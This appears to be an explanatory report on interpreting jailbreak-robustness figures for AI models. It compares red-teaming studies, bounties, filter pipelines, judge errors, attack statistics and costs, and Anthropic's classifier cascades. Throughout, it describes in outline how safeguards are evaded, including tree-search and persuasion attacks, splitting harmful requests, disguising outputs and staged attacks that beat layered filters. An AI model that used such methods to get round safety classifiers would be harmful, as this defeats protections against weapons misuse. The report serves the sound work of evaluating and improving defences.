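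The institute found similar differences within a single model, which its red-teamers took five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and only 10 minutes for another kind of harm. A developer that publishes one figure for a whole model, or tests only biology, can therefore give a badly misleading impression of how well the model resists other kinds of misuse. Times also varied between models, from 20 minutes for one whose weights anyone can download to five hours for a well-defended closed one.

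By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Those systems were older than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so this doesn't contradict FAR.AI's zeros, but it suggests that skilled people with enough time can succeed where simple combinations fail.

Expert time is scarce as well as costly. Different experts will try different things, so a developer that hires two or three people learns only how long those people took. The institute expects a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one, but it did not measure this.

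### Public competitions and bounties

A bounty programme pays outsiders who report a jailbreak. It brings in far more people, with more varied ideas, than a company could hire, and the organiser pays mainly for successful attacks. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems, has a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers for its public jailbreak and prompt-injection contests. Red-teamers spent thousands of hours attacking Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers.

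A bounty can give the strongest evidence of any method, but only if enough capable people try. The organiser learns whether anyone found a jailbreak that met the rules and chose to report it. Someone with a valuable jailbreak may prefer to keep or sell it, and a small prize may attract only people who lose little by reporting theirs. An unclaimed prize is therefore weak evidence unless the organiser also reports the size of the prize, the number of participants and an estimate of the hours they spent.

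Testers can reuse the attacks afterwards. The AI Security Institute took attacks from a public competition it had run with Gray Swan and compared how well different models resisted them. More capable models were hardly more robust, and general capability explained less than 10% of the variation between models. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

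Gray Swan also uses what it learns from its contests to build benchmarks. In December 2026, it launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers using prompt injection compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best performer, 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst, 94.3% of the time. Google's result doesn't overturn FAR.AI's finding on Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the tracker tested a later model against a different threat. The tracker also showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, which a test with a few attempts would miss.

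Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It says it pays for the public ones itself and keeps full editorial control over the results. Since the results are open, outsiders can at least check some of them.

### Choices that change the result

#### One layer or the whole pipeline

Jailbreak researchers have often attacked a model on its own, although a real product may have filters around it. To see how much difference filters make, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tried ten published jailbreak methods on seven models with six different filters. Most of the filters checked both the prompt and the answer. One method succeeded 99% of the time on Mistral-7B, a small open model, without a filter. Five of the six filters caught every attempt using that method, and the sixth let 22% through. Nearly every method could be detected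 by at least one filter.

The study shows that a success rate against a bare model can greatly exaggerate the danger of a product. It is weaker evidence that the filters would stop a determined attacker, because most of the jailbreaks were not designed to get past filters and the models are now old. One filter, PromptGuard, caught nearly everything but also flagged every harmless prompt. The study's "pass rate" counts attempts that neither the input nor the output filter detected, whether or not the model gave a harmful answer, so it does not measure how often attacks on the complete pipeline succeed.

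The filters also differed in speed and in how often they flagged harmless prompts. LlamaGuard took about 0.03 seconds per sample and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless prompts. OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model used as a filter, missed fewer harmful prompts but took about seven seconds and cost roughly one cent per sample, and it wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones. To match the topics of the harmful prompts, Xin and colleagues had used harmless ones such as questions about the history of bomb technology. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer questions like these, so a filter should raise fewer false alarms in normal use.

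Tests of the whole pipeline are more relevant to a release decision, while tests of one layer, such as OpenAI's jailbreak tests of Astra, show the developer what to repair.

A model's settings can matter as much as its filters. According to Help Net Security, turning on reasoning mode in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks against it by more than 40 percentage points. FAR.AI mostly tested models at or near their highest reasoning level, where it expected them to be hardest to break. Customers who choose a faster or cheaper setting may therefore get less protection than the leaderboard shows.

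#### What the attacker knows and how often they can try

An attacker who sees a classifier's confidence scores, as in some of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, can tell which changes to an attack help. Fable 5 users see a notice when a request is diverted, so an attacker can also tell when the classifier has triggered. The expert who wrote FAR.AI's 500 combinations had less information, and relied on past experience without tuning the attacks to any particular model. The "expert-guided" figures should therefore not be confused with the results of expert red teaming.

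The number of attempts also matters. Gray Swan's 2.3% is the success rate within 15 attacks, and the rate for a single attack cannot be higher. An "attack success rate" from a tester who allows one attempt is therefore not comparable with one from a tester who allows 15.

#### Account bans

In the first screening stage, FAR.AI sent each model 60,000 prompts seeking dangerous help. A developer that reviews its logs would probably ban an ordinary customer who did this. FAR.AI's cost formula leaves out lost accounts, so it may understate the cost of finding a jailbreak on a well-monitored service. But someone who copies a finished jailbreak from a forum needs far fewer requests and may never attract attention.

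Testing with bans switched off shows how strong the filters are. Leaving bans on is more realistic, but the result then depends partly on how easily the testers can open new accounts. Ideally a developer would test both ways, since bans might deter someone searching for a jailbreak but do very little against someone who already has one.

#### Who judges the answers

FAR.AI had too many answers for people to read, so it used a language model as the judge. The judge scored how fully each answer complied, how relevant it was and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. An answer had to pass all three checks to count as a successful attack. Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers. By their labels, the judge had wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and had missed 23.6% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology.

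This is a serious limitation because an attack must score at least three-quarters to count as universal. If the judge's misses were spread evenly, an attack that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall short. In biology, an attack that worked every time would score only about 67%. The misses can't be quite that even, because the team recorded ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3. But random search found none in biology on any of the four main models, and the judge's misses may be part of the reason.

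The labelled answers included 200 from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after review none was a real jailbreak. So nobody knows how often the judge misses successful jailbreaks on Claude and GPT models. Timm and colleagues argue that judging errors don't affect the ranking. That seems right when one model has 448 jailbreaks and another has none, but it would be much less convincing for two models with similar scores.

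Human judges are not fully reliable either. Reviewers who knew neither verdict rechecked 84 answers on which the first human label and the automated judge disagreed. They reversed 18 of the human labels, including those on all five GPT-5.5 answers that people had originally labelled as jailbroken.

The labellers, who were not weapons specialists, checked whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess, not whether it was correct. The AI Security Institute reports that its own jailbreaks extracted information nearly as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. An attack success rate also doesn't measure what a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools. That factor has the most weight in a draft rating system from the Frontier Model Forum, which Tom's Hardware covered in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

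## Working out what a robustness figure means

Suppose a test finds that 5% of jailbreak attempts succeed. Whether that is low enough depends on how many times an attacker can try, what each attempt costs, and how many harmless requests the safeguard handles alongside the harmful ones. The calculation is simple, but it relies on assumptions that often fail. When they do, the answer can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

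### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are also independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next, then the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 50 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
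| 5% | 40% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% |

So a safeguard that stops 95% of attempts would probably fail against someone willing to try 50 times. The formula also works in reverse. If the attacks in Gray Swan's tracker were independent, the 2.3% success rate against Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks would mean a rate of about 0.16% for a single attack.

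Real attempts are rarely independent, mainly because some requests are much harder to get answered than others. If the 5% average comes from a test where one request in 20 always gets through and the other 19 never do, someone who wants an answer to one particular request has a 5% chance of success however often they try. Resending identical text to a classifier usually produces the same verdict, so an attacker must change the text for the next attempt to count as new. Attackers also learn from refusals, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula implies, while account bans reduce the number of attempts they get.

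Some published data show how large the error can be. Nicola Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's models with automated attacks. The strongest was a tree search, in which an attacking model writes several versions of a request, keeps the most promising ones and rewrites them based on the replies, for up to three rounds. By the study's original count, Fable 5 gave harmful answers to 477 of 7,826 requests under this attack, 247 of them in the first round. If every round had the same independent chance of success as the first, three rounds would have succeeded on about 720. The actual total was a third lower, even though the attacker could adapt, because the first round had already succeeded on the easy requests and most of the rest were harder.

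The formula is therefore best used as a rough warning that the chance of a successful attack may not stay low over many attempts, even if it is low for each one. A developer that wants to know what happens within 50 attempts should have its testers make 50 attempts and count the successes.

### Zero successes

Some attacks may still work even if a test finds none that do. Suppose a share *q* of all the attacks in some large pool would work. The chance that *n* attacks drawn at random all fail is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *q* gives the largest share that is still reasonably plausible. For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 random combinations had failed against Fable 5, the rule gave a limit of about 0.3%, which FAR.AI used in its lower bound on the cost of breaking the model.

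The bound applies only to attacks from the same pool as those tested. Franco also tried a persuasion attack, which rewords a request once and doesn't react to the reply. Against Fable 5, it failed on all of the roughly 500 requests about privacy, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.6%. Tree search succeeded on six of those same requests, or 1.2%, twice the bound. The calculation was correct, but it covered only persuasion attacks. Similarly, the 0.3% from FAR.AI's random combinations doesn't cover an expert who chooses attacks deliberately, and the expert's 500 failures don't support a similar bound for other experts, because those attempts weren't a random sample.

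The bound also assumes that the judge detects every successful attack. If a test scores each answer separately and its judge misses about a quarter of the harmful ones, as FAR.AI's did, the bound after 1,000 failed attempts rises from 0.3% to 0.4%.

A single successful attack is easier to interpret, because it proves that the safeguards can be bypassed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, ran covert tests of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators got usable help with planning an attack from every platform in less than 12 hours of testing each. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests included too few trials for statistical significance and didn't support comparisons between platforms. This limits what anyone can infer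 about how often the safeguards fail, but the tests still show that they can fail on all four platforms.

### Rare harmful requests

A developer also needs to know what a detection rate means in ordinary traffic, where almost every request is harmless. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its classifier has a 0.1% false positive rate. The classifier detects 95% of harmful requests in normal use, but only 60% when attackers disguise them.

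| | 95% detection | 60% detection under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 95 | 60 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 40 |
| Harmless requests flagged | About 10,000 | About 10,000 |
| Share of flagged requests that are harmful | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even with the better detection rate, reviewers would see more than 100 harmless requests for every harmful one. At three minutes each, checking them all would take about 500 hours. The developer could instead block every flagged request without review, but that would mean refusing about 10,000 legitimate requests to stop 95 harmful ones. This might be justified if the harmful requests sought help with a biological weapon, but not if they sought a mildly offensive joke.

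Under attack, the classifier misses eight times as many requests, but the total number of flags falls by only 35, from about 10,095 to 10,060. Random variation alone would change a total of that size by around 100, so the developer would not notice the attack by counting flags. The developer would have to send disguised test requests through the system or look for misses in some other way.

The least certain number in the table is the 100 harmful requests, because a developer can count the ones it catches but only estimate the ones it misses. If there were 1,000, about 9% of the flags in normal use would be correct with the same classifier. The calculation also treats each request as coming from a different person. If one user sent all 100, catching 60 might be enough to identify the account.

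### xAI's filter figures

xAI has published a useful example of how far detection can fall. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives false negative rates for an input filter that blocks restricted biological and chemical knowledge. The filter missed 3% of plainly worded biology requests and 20% when the testers added an attack. For chemistry, the rate rose from 0% to 12%. xAI calls the attack "prompt injection", although the test used single prompts seeking restricted knowledge, which makes it closer to a jailbreak.

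Out of 100 harmful biology requests, the filter would miss about 3 without the attack and 20 with it. The model behind the filter might still refuse those 20. The card doesn't give the filter's false positive rate, so nobody can fill in the rest of the table above for it.

Another result in the same card shows why the denominator matters. One version of Grok 4.1 answered 7% of harmful requests without a jailbreak but only 2% with one. The second figure is probably lower because the jailbreak test used only requests the model had already refused, which would leave out the ones it answers most readily. xAI also disclosed that an error had limited the same refusal test in earlier cards to English prompts, so the new multilingual figures aren't directly comparable with the old ones.

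The company now does business as SpaceXAI. Its latest card, the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), reports that Grok 4.6 refused 100% of dangerous biology and chemistry queries in two internal test sets, up from 97.9% and 96.7% for Grok 4.5. It doesn't report the filter's miss rates with and without an attack, or how many queries the test sets contained. By the rule of three, no misses in 100 random queries would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 3%, and no misses in 3,000 with a rate of up to 0.1%.

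SpaceXAI reports that the share of attacks in its standard jailbreak set that got disallowed help fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04% for Grok 4.6. On StrongREJECT, another jailbreak test, the share rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Longer attacks, including ones spread over several turns, succeeded 1.0% of the time against Grok 4.6, but there is no figure for Grok 4.5. Whether the newer model appears much safer or less safe than its predecessor therefore depends on which of the first two results is quoted.

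### What an attack costs

If attempts are independent and the attacker continues until one works, the expected number of attempts is 1/*p*, so

expected cost = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

Developers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Grok 4.5 launched at $2 per million tokens of input and $6 per million of output, while Claude Opus 4.8 cost $5 and $25. An attempt with 2,000 tokens in and 1,000 out would cost 1 cent on Grok and 3.5 cents on Opus. At a 5% success rate, an attacker would expect to pay 20 cents or 70 cents for one success. Even at 0.1%, the cost would be only $10 or $35.

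Tokens are so cheap that an attacker's other expenses matter far more. Suppose, with invented prices, that the developer closes an account after 20 suspicious requests and a replacement costs $20. This adds $1 to every attempt. If someone paid $40 an hour spends three minutes checking each answer, that adds another $2. At a 5% success rate, the expected cost of one success on Opus rises from 70 cents to about $61. In this example, account bans raise the cost more than a large increase in token prices would.

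Whether the cost deters an attacker depends on how much the jailbreak adds to their expected gain. Consider a criminal who hopes to extort $100,000 and has a 5% chance of succeeding without the model and a 10% chance with it. The jailbreak is worth 5% of $100,000, or $5,000. If finding one costs $14,200, FAR.AI's lower-bound estimate for Fable 5, the criminal would expect to lose money by looking for it. If the victim could pay $1 million, the jailbreak would be worth $50,000, and the same cost would not deter the criminal.

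The price of finding an attack can be less of an obstacle than it looks, because the attacker pays it once and can use the attack against many victims until the developer fixes the weakness. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try others. The relevant price is then that of the model that is cheapest to break among those that can do the job, so making Fable 5 harder to break mainly protects against uses that less capable models can't help with.

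The comparison makes least sense for attackers who aren't after money. Someone planning a mass killing expects no income to weigh against the $14,200, so the question is whether they can afford it. A well-funded group could, but a lone attacker with little money might not be able to, and might also lack the skill to run the search.

### Why tests of the same model disagree

Franco concludes that even the best-tested models are "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks on one of those models, Fable 5, and found no universal jailbreak. Both findings can be true because the tests measured very different things.

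| | Franco | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a success | A harmful answer to one request, using any prompt | One attack that gets answers to at least 54 of 72 requests in a domain |
| Harms tested | Ten categories, including insults, privacy, copyright, child safety and hacking | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, cyber |
| Attempts allowed | In tree search, a new search for each request, with prompts rewritten after each reply | 1,500 combinations fixed in advance |
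| Result for Fable 5 | Tree search succeeded on 393 of 7,826 requests (5.0%) | No universal jailbreaks |

Much of the difference comes from what each test counted as a success. Franco's attacker could use a different prompt for each request, whereas FAR.AI needed one reusable attack. Suppose a fixed attack had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer to each request. FAR.AI dropped any attack that succeeded on fewer than 4 of the first 8 requests. This one would pass only about once in 2,700 tries, and it would have practically no chance of reaching 54 out of 72. A model can therefore give hundreds of harmful answers in a test like Franco's yet have none of the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI was looking for.

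The word "jailbreak" covers very different harms, and attacks on Fable 5 succeeded far more often for some than for others. Across tree search and persuasion combined, its worst subcategory was misinformation, where 21.7% of attempts succeeded. In cybersecurity, tree search succeeded on only 4 of roughly 730 requests, and neither method got an answer to any request about developing exploits. Anthropic concentrates its extra protection in areas like cybersecurity. According to SecurityWeek, the fallback to Opus 4.8 also covers biology. Franco's list has no separate category for biological or chemical weapons, so its 5.0% figure doesn't estimate how often someone could get help with one.

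A single "attempt" can include many prompts. In Franco's tree search, an attempt is a whole search. Another of the study's methods could send up to 96 prompts for one request, in eight parallel streams of 12, and this counted as one attempt. Using 5% in the formula for repeated attempts as if it were the chance that a single prompt succeeds would make Fable 5 look much weaker than it was.

Franco and FAR.AI got similar results where their tests were most alike. Franco also used fixed disguises for requests, such as encodings and role-play templates, which don't change in response to refusals. These worked on Fable 5 in 17 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.04%. FAR.AI didn't find anything using combinations of fixed techniques.

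#### The judges and the blank replies

Franco's figures change even when only the judging changes. The study's June 2026 version counted an answer as harmful if two of three judging models agreed, and gave a success rate of 6.1% for tree search on Fable 5. The later version required four out of five and gave 5.0%. For tree search and persuasion together, the rate was 4.45% if one judge's vote was enough and 0.82% if all five had to agree. Fable 5 was the most robust of the three models under every rule, but the order of Opus 4.8 and the newer Fable 5.1 depended on the rule. These rates could also be too low, because the judges saw only answers that an automated scorer had already flagged. Nobody has checked the main results by hand on a large scale.

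Fable 5 returned a blank reply to 44% of the tree-search and persuasion attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a non-blank reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. Franco infers that much of Fable 5's advantage against tree search comes from refusing to answer. But a blank reply is still a failure for the attacker, so the 5.0% is the better guide to risk. Whether the extra refusals are worth having depends on how many harmless requests the model also leaves unanswered, which the study didn't measure because it used only harmful ones.

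Both of Franco's broad conclusions go further than the data. About 95% of the tree searches on Fable 5 failed, so "reliably breakable" is fair only if the attacker will accept any harmful answer from a list of thousands. Franco also argues that with millions of interactions a day, such a success rate would produce a steady stream of harmful outputs, but this applies a rate measured on determined attackers to everybody. If 100 of 10 million requests were each backed by a full tree search, a 5% success rate would produce about five harmful answers. Franco notes that production safeguards outside the test, such as output filters and monitoring, would reduce real-world success further.

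Neither test shows whether an attacker who adapts to refusals could get weapons help from Fable 5. FAR.AI tested the relevant harms but didn't use an attacker of that kind. Franco did, though mostly on other harms. GAO's investigators pursued serious attack plans, but they did so in the spring, before Anthropic released Fable 5.

A result for one version may not hold for the next. The persuasion attack succeeded 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model for the second test, which may explain part of the increase, and considers the evidence for an increase stronger than the evidence for its size.

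#### An average and the best attack

The results for Grok 4.5 conflict even more sharply. SpaceXAI reports that its standard jailbreaks succeeded against the model 0.73% of the time, while FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks on it. An average over many attacks can be very low even if a few of them nearly always work. If one technique in 137 succeeded every time and the rest never did, the average would be 0.73%, but an attacker who knew that technique would have no reason to use any other. The tests also used different attacks, which may explain part of the conflict. For release decisions, the success rate of the best known attack is usually more important than the average.

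SpaceXAI's cybersecurity test reverses FAR.AI's ranking. Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of the harmful and dual-use requests, compared with 35.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covers requests that SpaceXAI thinks a model should refuse, and OpenAI may allow some of them on purpose. FAR.AI instead measured whether a model still refuses when someone uses a jailbreak.

### Questions to ask about a published figure

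- Does one harmful answer count as a success, or must the same attack work on most of a list?
- Is the rate a share of prompts, of whole searches, of requests, or only of the requests the model answered?
- How many times could the attacker try each request, and could they change the attack after a refusal?
- Where did the attacks come from, and did the testers draw them at random or choose them?
- Which harms did the test cover, and how did the model do on the worst of them?
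- How well did the single best attack work?
- Which safeguard layers were running, and did the developer ban accounts during the test?
- Who judged the answers, how many real successes did they miss, and how much does the figure change under a stricter rule?
- If the result is 0% or 100%, how many trials produced it?
- How many harmless requests did the same system block, and were they typical of ordinary traffic?
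- What would the attack cost someone who had to discover it, and what would it cost someone who copied it?
- Did the testers use the version and settings that customers have now?

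## Adding protection around a weak layer

If the answers to those questions confirm that a layer is weak, the developer has options short of cancelling the release. It can retrain the layer, move its threshold, add another layer, limit who gets access, keep data and monitor it for misuse, ban accounts, or patch weaknesses quickly as people find them. Developers usually combine several of these. The downsides vary a lot and affect different people. A stricter threshold mostly hurts people doing legitimate work near the boundary, while keeping data mostly hurts businesses with confidential information.

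| Option | Blocked legitimate work | Computing | Delay | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the layer | Can go up or down | Training and new tests | Weeks or months | Little, unless the developer trains on users' data |
| Move the threshold | Goes up as the layer gets stricter | Almost none | Almost none | None |
| Add another layer | Each layer adds its own false alarms | About 1% to 24% in two versions of Anthropic's classifiers | Time to build and test it | Little, if it keeps no data |
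| Limit access | Everyone without approval loses out | Almost none | Time to vet each applicant | Applicants have to prove who they are |
| Keep data and monitor | Little | Storage and repeated scans | None before release, but detection may come after the harm | High for confidential work |
| Ban accounts | A wrongful ban stops all of a customer's work | Almost none | None | The developer has to link activity to a customer |
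| Patch fast | Often goes up at first | Retraining and new tests | Attackers can use the weakness until the patch is ready | Staff may have to read the conversations involved |

### The safety margin

Moving the threshold is the quickest fix because the developer doesn't have to train anything. A classifier scores each request for how harmful it looks, and the developer chooses the threshold at which the classifier blocks a request. Suppose a plainly worded request for ransomware scores 0.9, and disguising it lowers the score to 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 lets the disguised request through, while a threshold of 0.3 blocks it. The stricter threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.5, which might include a programmer's question about a login page that keeps crashing. A better disguise that lowers the score to 0.2 gets past both thresholds.

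The band between the two thresholds corresponds to Anthropic's safety margin. Anthropic argues that the margin also limits what attackers gain, because many jailbreaks get no further than this band. That is plausible for attackers who alter their requests slightly to get past the boundary. But a disguise that makes a very harmful request look completely ordinary gets past the whole margin at once.

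Fable 5's launch classifiers, which had a much wider margin, triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic. They covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers to copy its abilities). Anthropic's earlier classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. These figures suggest that ordinary users ran into Fable's classifiers much more often, though they aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers cover many more topics.

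Sending blocked requests to a less capable model makes each false alarm less disruptive, so the developer can tolerate more of them. Anthropic calls an answer from Opus 4.8 a far better experience than an outright refusal. This only makes sense if the second model is safe enough to answer requests that the developer won't let the first one handle.

Even with the fallback, the safeguards measurably lower performance. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* compares two versions of one model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks. Fable 5.1, with the full safeguards, scored 55.8%, and Mythos 5.1, which has lighter ones, scored 60.9%. The full safeguards therefore appear to lower the score by about five percentage points, even though Opus 4.8 completed the cybersecurity tasks that Fable's classifiers diverted. That difference is an average over many kinds of coding, and it would be much larger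 for someone whose whole job is close to what the classifiers divert, such as a penetration tester.

### Retraining the biology classifier

A developer can launch with a very wide safety margin and narrow it later. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how Anthropic did this with biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with almost all biology queries blocked, because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon and that harmful requests can look like ordinary research. The blood pressure drug captopril, for example, came from work on the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

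Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules on what to allow and block, and described harmless uses in much more detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. In August, it reported that the update had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users can now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results or explain symptoms, and health professionals get more help with clinical work. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional biology research outside restricted access programmes.

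Retraining can reduce false alarms and misses at the same time, which moving a threshold cannot do. An 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show that both fell, since Anthropic could have produced the same drop by loosening the threshold and accepting more misses. The best evidence would be the miss rate before and after the update, measured against people trying to beat the classifier. Anthropic checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but it didn't publish a miss rate with the announcement.

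Counts of blocked requests can also fall because the developer has changed its rules. Anthropic says users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards than from Fable 5's previous ones. Part of the reduction comes from letting Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, so the 60% doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Anthropic had blocked Fable 5 from finding flaws that other models can't find, as part of a high-risk category. It may have good reasons for allowing this now, because defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them. Fable 5.1 is still not allowed to write exploits for the flaws it finds.

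### Constitutional Classifiers as a worked case

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best publicly documented case of a developer improving a weak layer. They protect mainly against misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples that a language model wrote by following a constitution, a set of rules that might allow help with college chemistry homework but forbid help with making a chemical weapon.

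The first version, in 2025, had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. In Anthropic's test, adding the classifiers raised the share of jailbreak attempts refused from 14% to over 95%. Anthropic reports that they also added 23.7% to computing costs and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 extra refusals per million requests. Participants in a public bug bounty found one universal jailbreak.

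Further testing found two weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that each looked harmless, or get the model to disguise its answer so that the output classifier didn't recognise it. Both kinds of attack also made the model less competent, so an attacker who got past the classifiers this way would get worse help. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. But because accuracy fell much less with one attack than with the other, someone might find another attack that reduces it even less.

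#### From one large classifier to a cascade

The exchange classifier, which reads question and answer together, had fewer than half as many serious failures per red-teaming attempt as the earlier pair of classifiers, but it needed 50% more computing. Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computing needed by using two stages. A classifier that needs little computing screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to one that needs more, which decides whether to block it. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because the second stage clears most of them.

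The savings are easy to reconstruct. In the first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run as the expensive one, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the expensive classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43

and the first stage accounts for more than three-quarters of that. The 2026 production version replaced the first stage with the linear probe on the model's internal activity, at almost no cost. With about 5.5% of traffic passed on, the total falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the first cascade's cost. This agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

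The probe has to score an answer while the model is still writing it, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If an answer becomes harmful only in its last paragraph, ordinary training would teach the probe to flag the harmless opening as well. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave most weight in training to the points where the probe's harm scores were highest. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't stop an answer.

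On a fixed set of recorded jailbreaks, the best probe let through about 1.4%, almost as few as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, but this matters less in a first stage that doesn't refuse anything. When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%.

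Unlike ordinary layering, a cascade can let a harmful exchange through if either stage misses it, because the second stage checks only what the first stage flags. If the first stage missed 2% of harmful exchanges and the second missed 5% of the rest, the cascade would miss 6.9%, more than the second stage would miss alone. For the first cascade, Anthropic therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks that its own red-teamers had collected.

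#### What the improvement amounts to

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older pair | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

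Anthropic says the final system requires roughly 1% extra computing, compared with 23.7% for the original.

The size of the reduction in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the 0.38% reported in 2025. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that figure is about a third. The probe greatly reduced computation but did not reduce refusals, since the final system refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones.

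The evidence that the final system is harder to break is encouraging but limited. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. If the final system had been exactly as weak as the older pair, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, but there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming independent attempts. The test conditions also varied, because Anthropic changed the bounty's payments and questions before testing the first cascade and the four systems didn't all protect the same model.

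Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that no bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the first cascade, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes a later automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's deployed classifiers. AISI notes that the attack took months of research and development, and that Anthropic designed the classifiers to resist attackers with less skill and time. The classifiers may be adequate against those attackers but not against the well-funded team described in Anthropic's higher level of chemical and biological danger.

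### When layers fail together

If improving one layer isn't enough, the developer can put another behind it. Suppose that one layer misses 40% of attacks and another misses 20%, and that an attack has to get past both. The combined miss rate is

share that passes the first layer × share of those that also passes the second

If the layers fail independently, the second misses 20% of the 40% of attacks that pass the first, so 8% get through (0.40 × 0.20). But attacks that fool one classifier often fool others. If the second layer misses half of the attacks that pass the first, 20% get through (0.40 × 0.50).

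That 20% is the worst possible result for these two layers. Out of 100 attacks, the second layer misses 20, and here all 20 are among the 40 that the first layer misses. The first layer adds nothing, because the second stops everything the first one stops. At the other extreme, the two layers never miss the same attack and nothing gets through. A developer that tests the layers separately learns only that they miss 40% and 20% of attacks, so it can't tell where between 0% and 20% the combined miss rate falls. To find out, it has to collect the attacks that beat the first layer and run them against the second.

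Layers are more likely to fail together if they use the same information or were trained on the same examples. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining two text classifiers helped only modestly more than using one. Adding the probe, which uses different information, helped much more, even though it was trained on the same kind of data. A developer choosing a second layer may therefore do better with a mediocre one that works differently than with a good one that closely resembles the first.

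A measured overlap in what the layers miss covers only the attacks tested, and an attacker can search for inputs that every layer misses. In FAR.AI's *STACK* study (2025), a staged attack succeeded 71% of the time against a layered pipeline that had blocked every attempt by an earlier attack.

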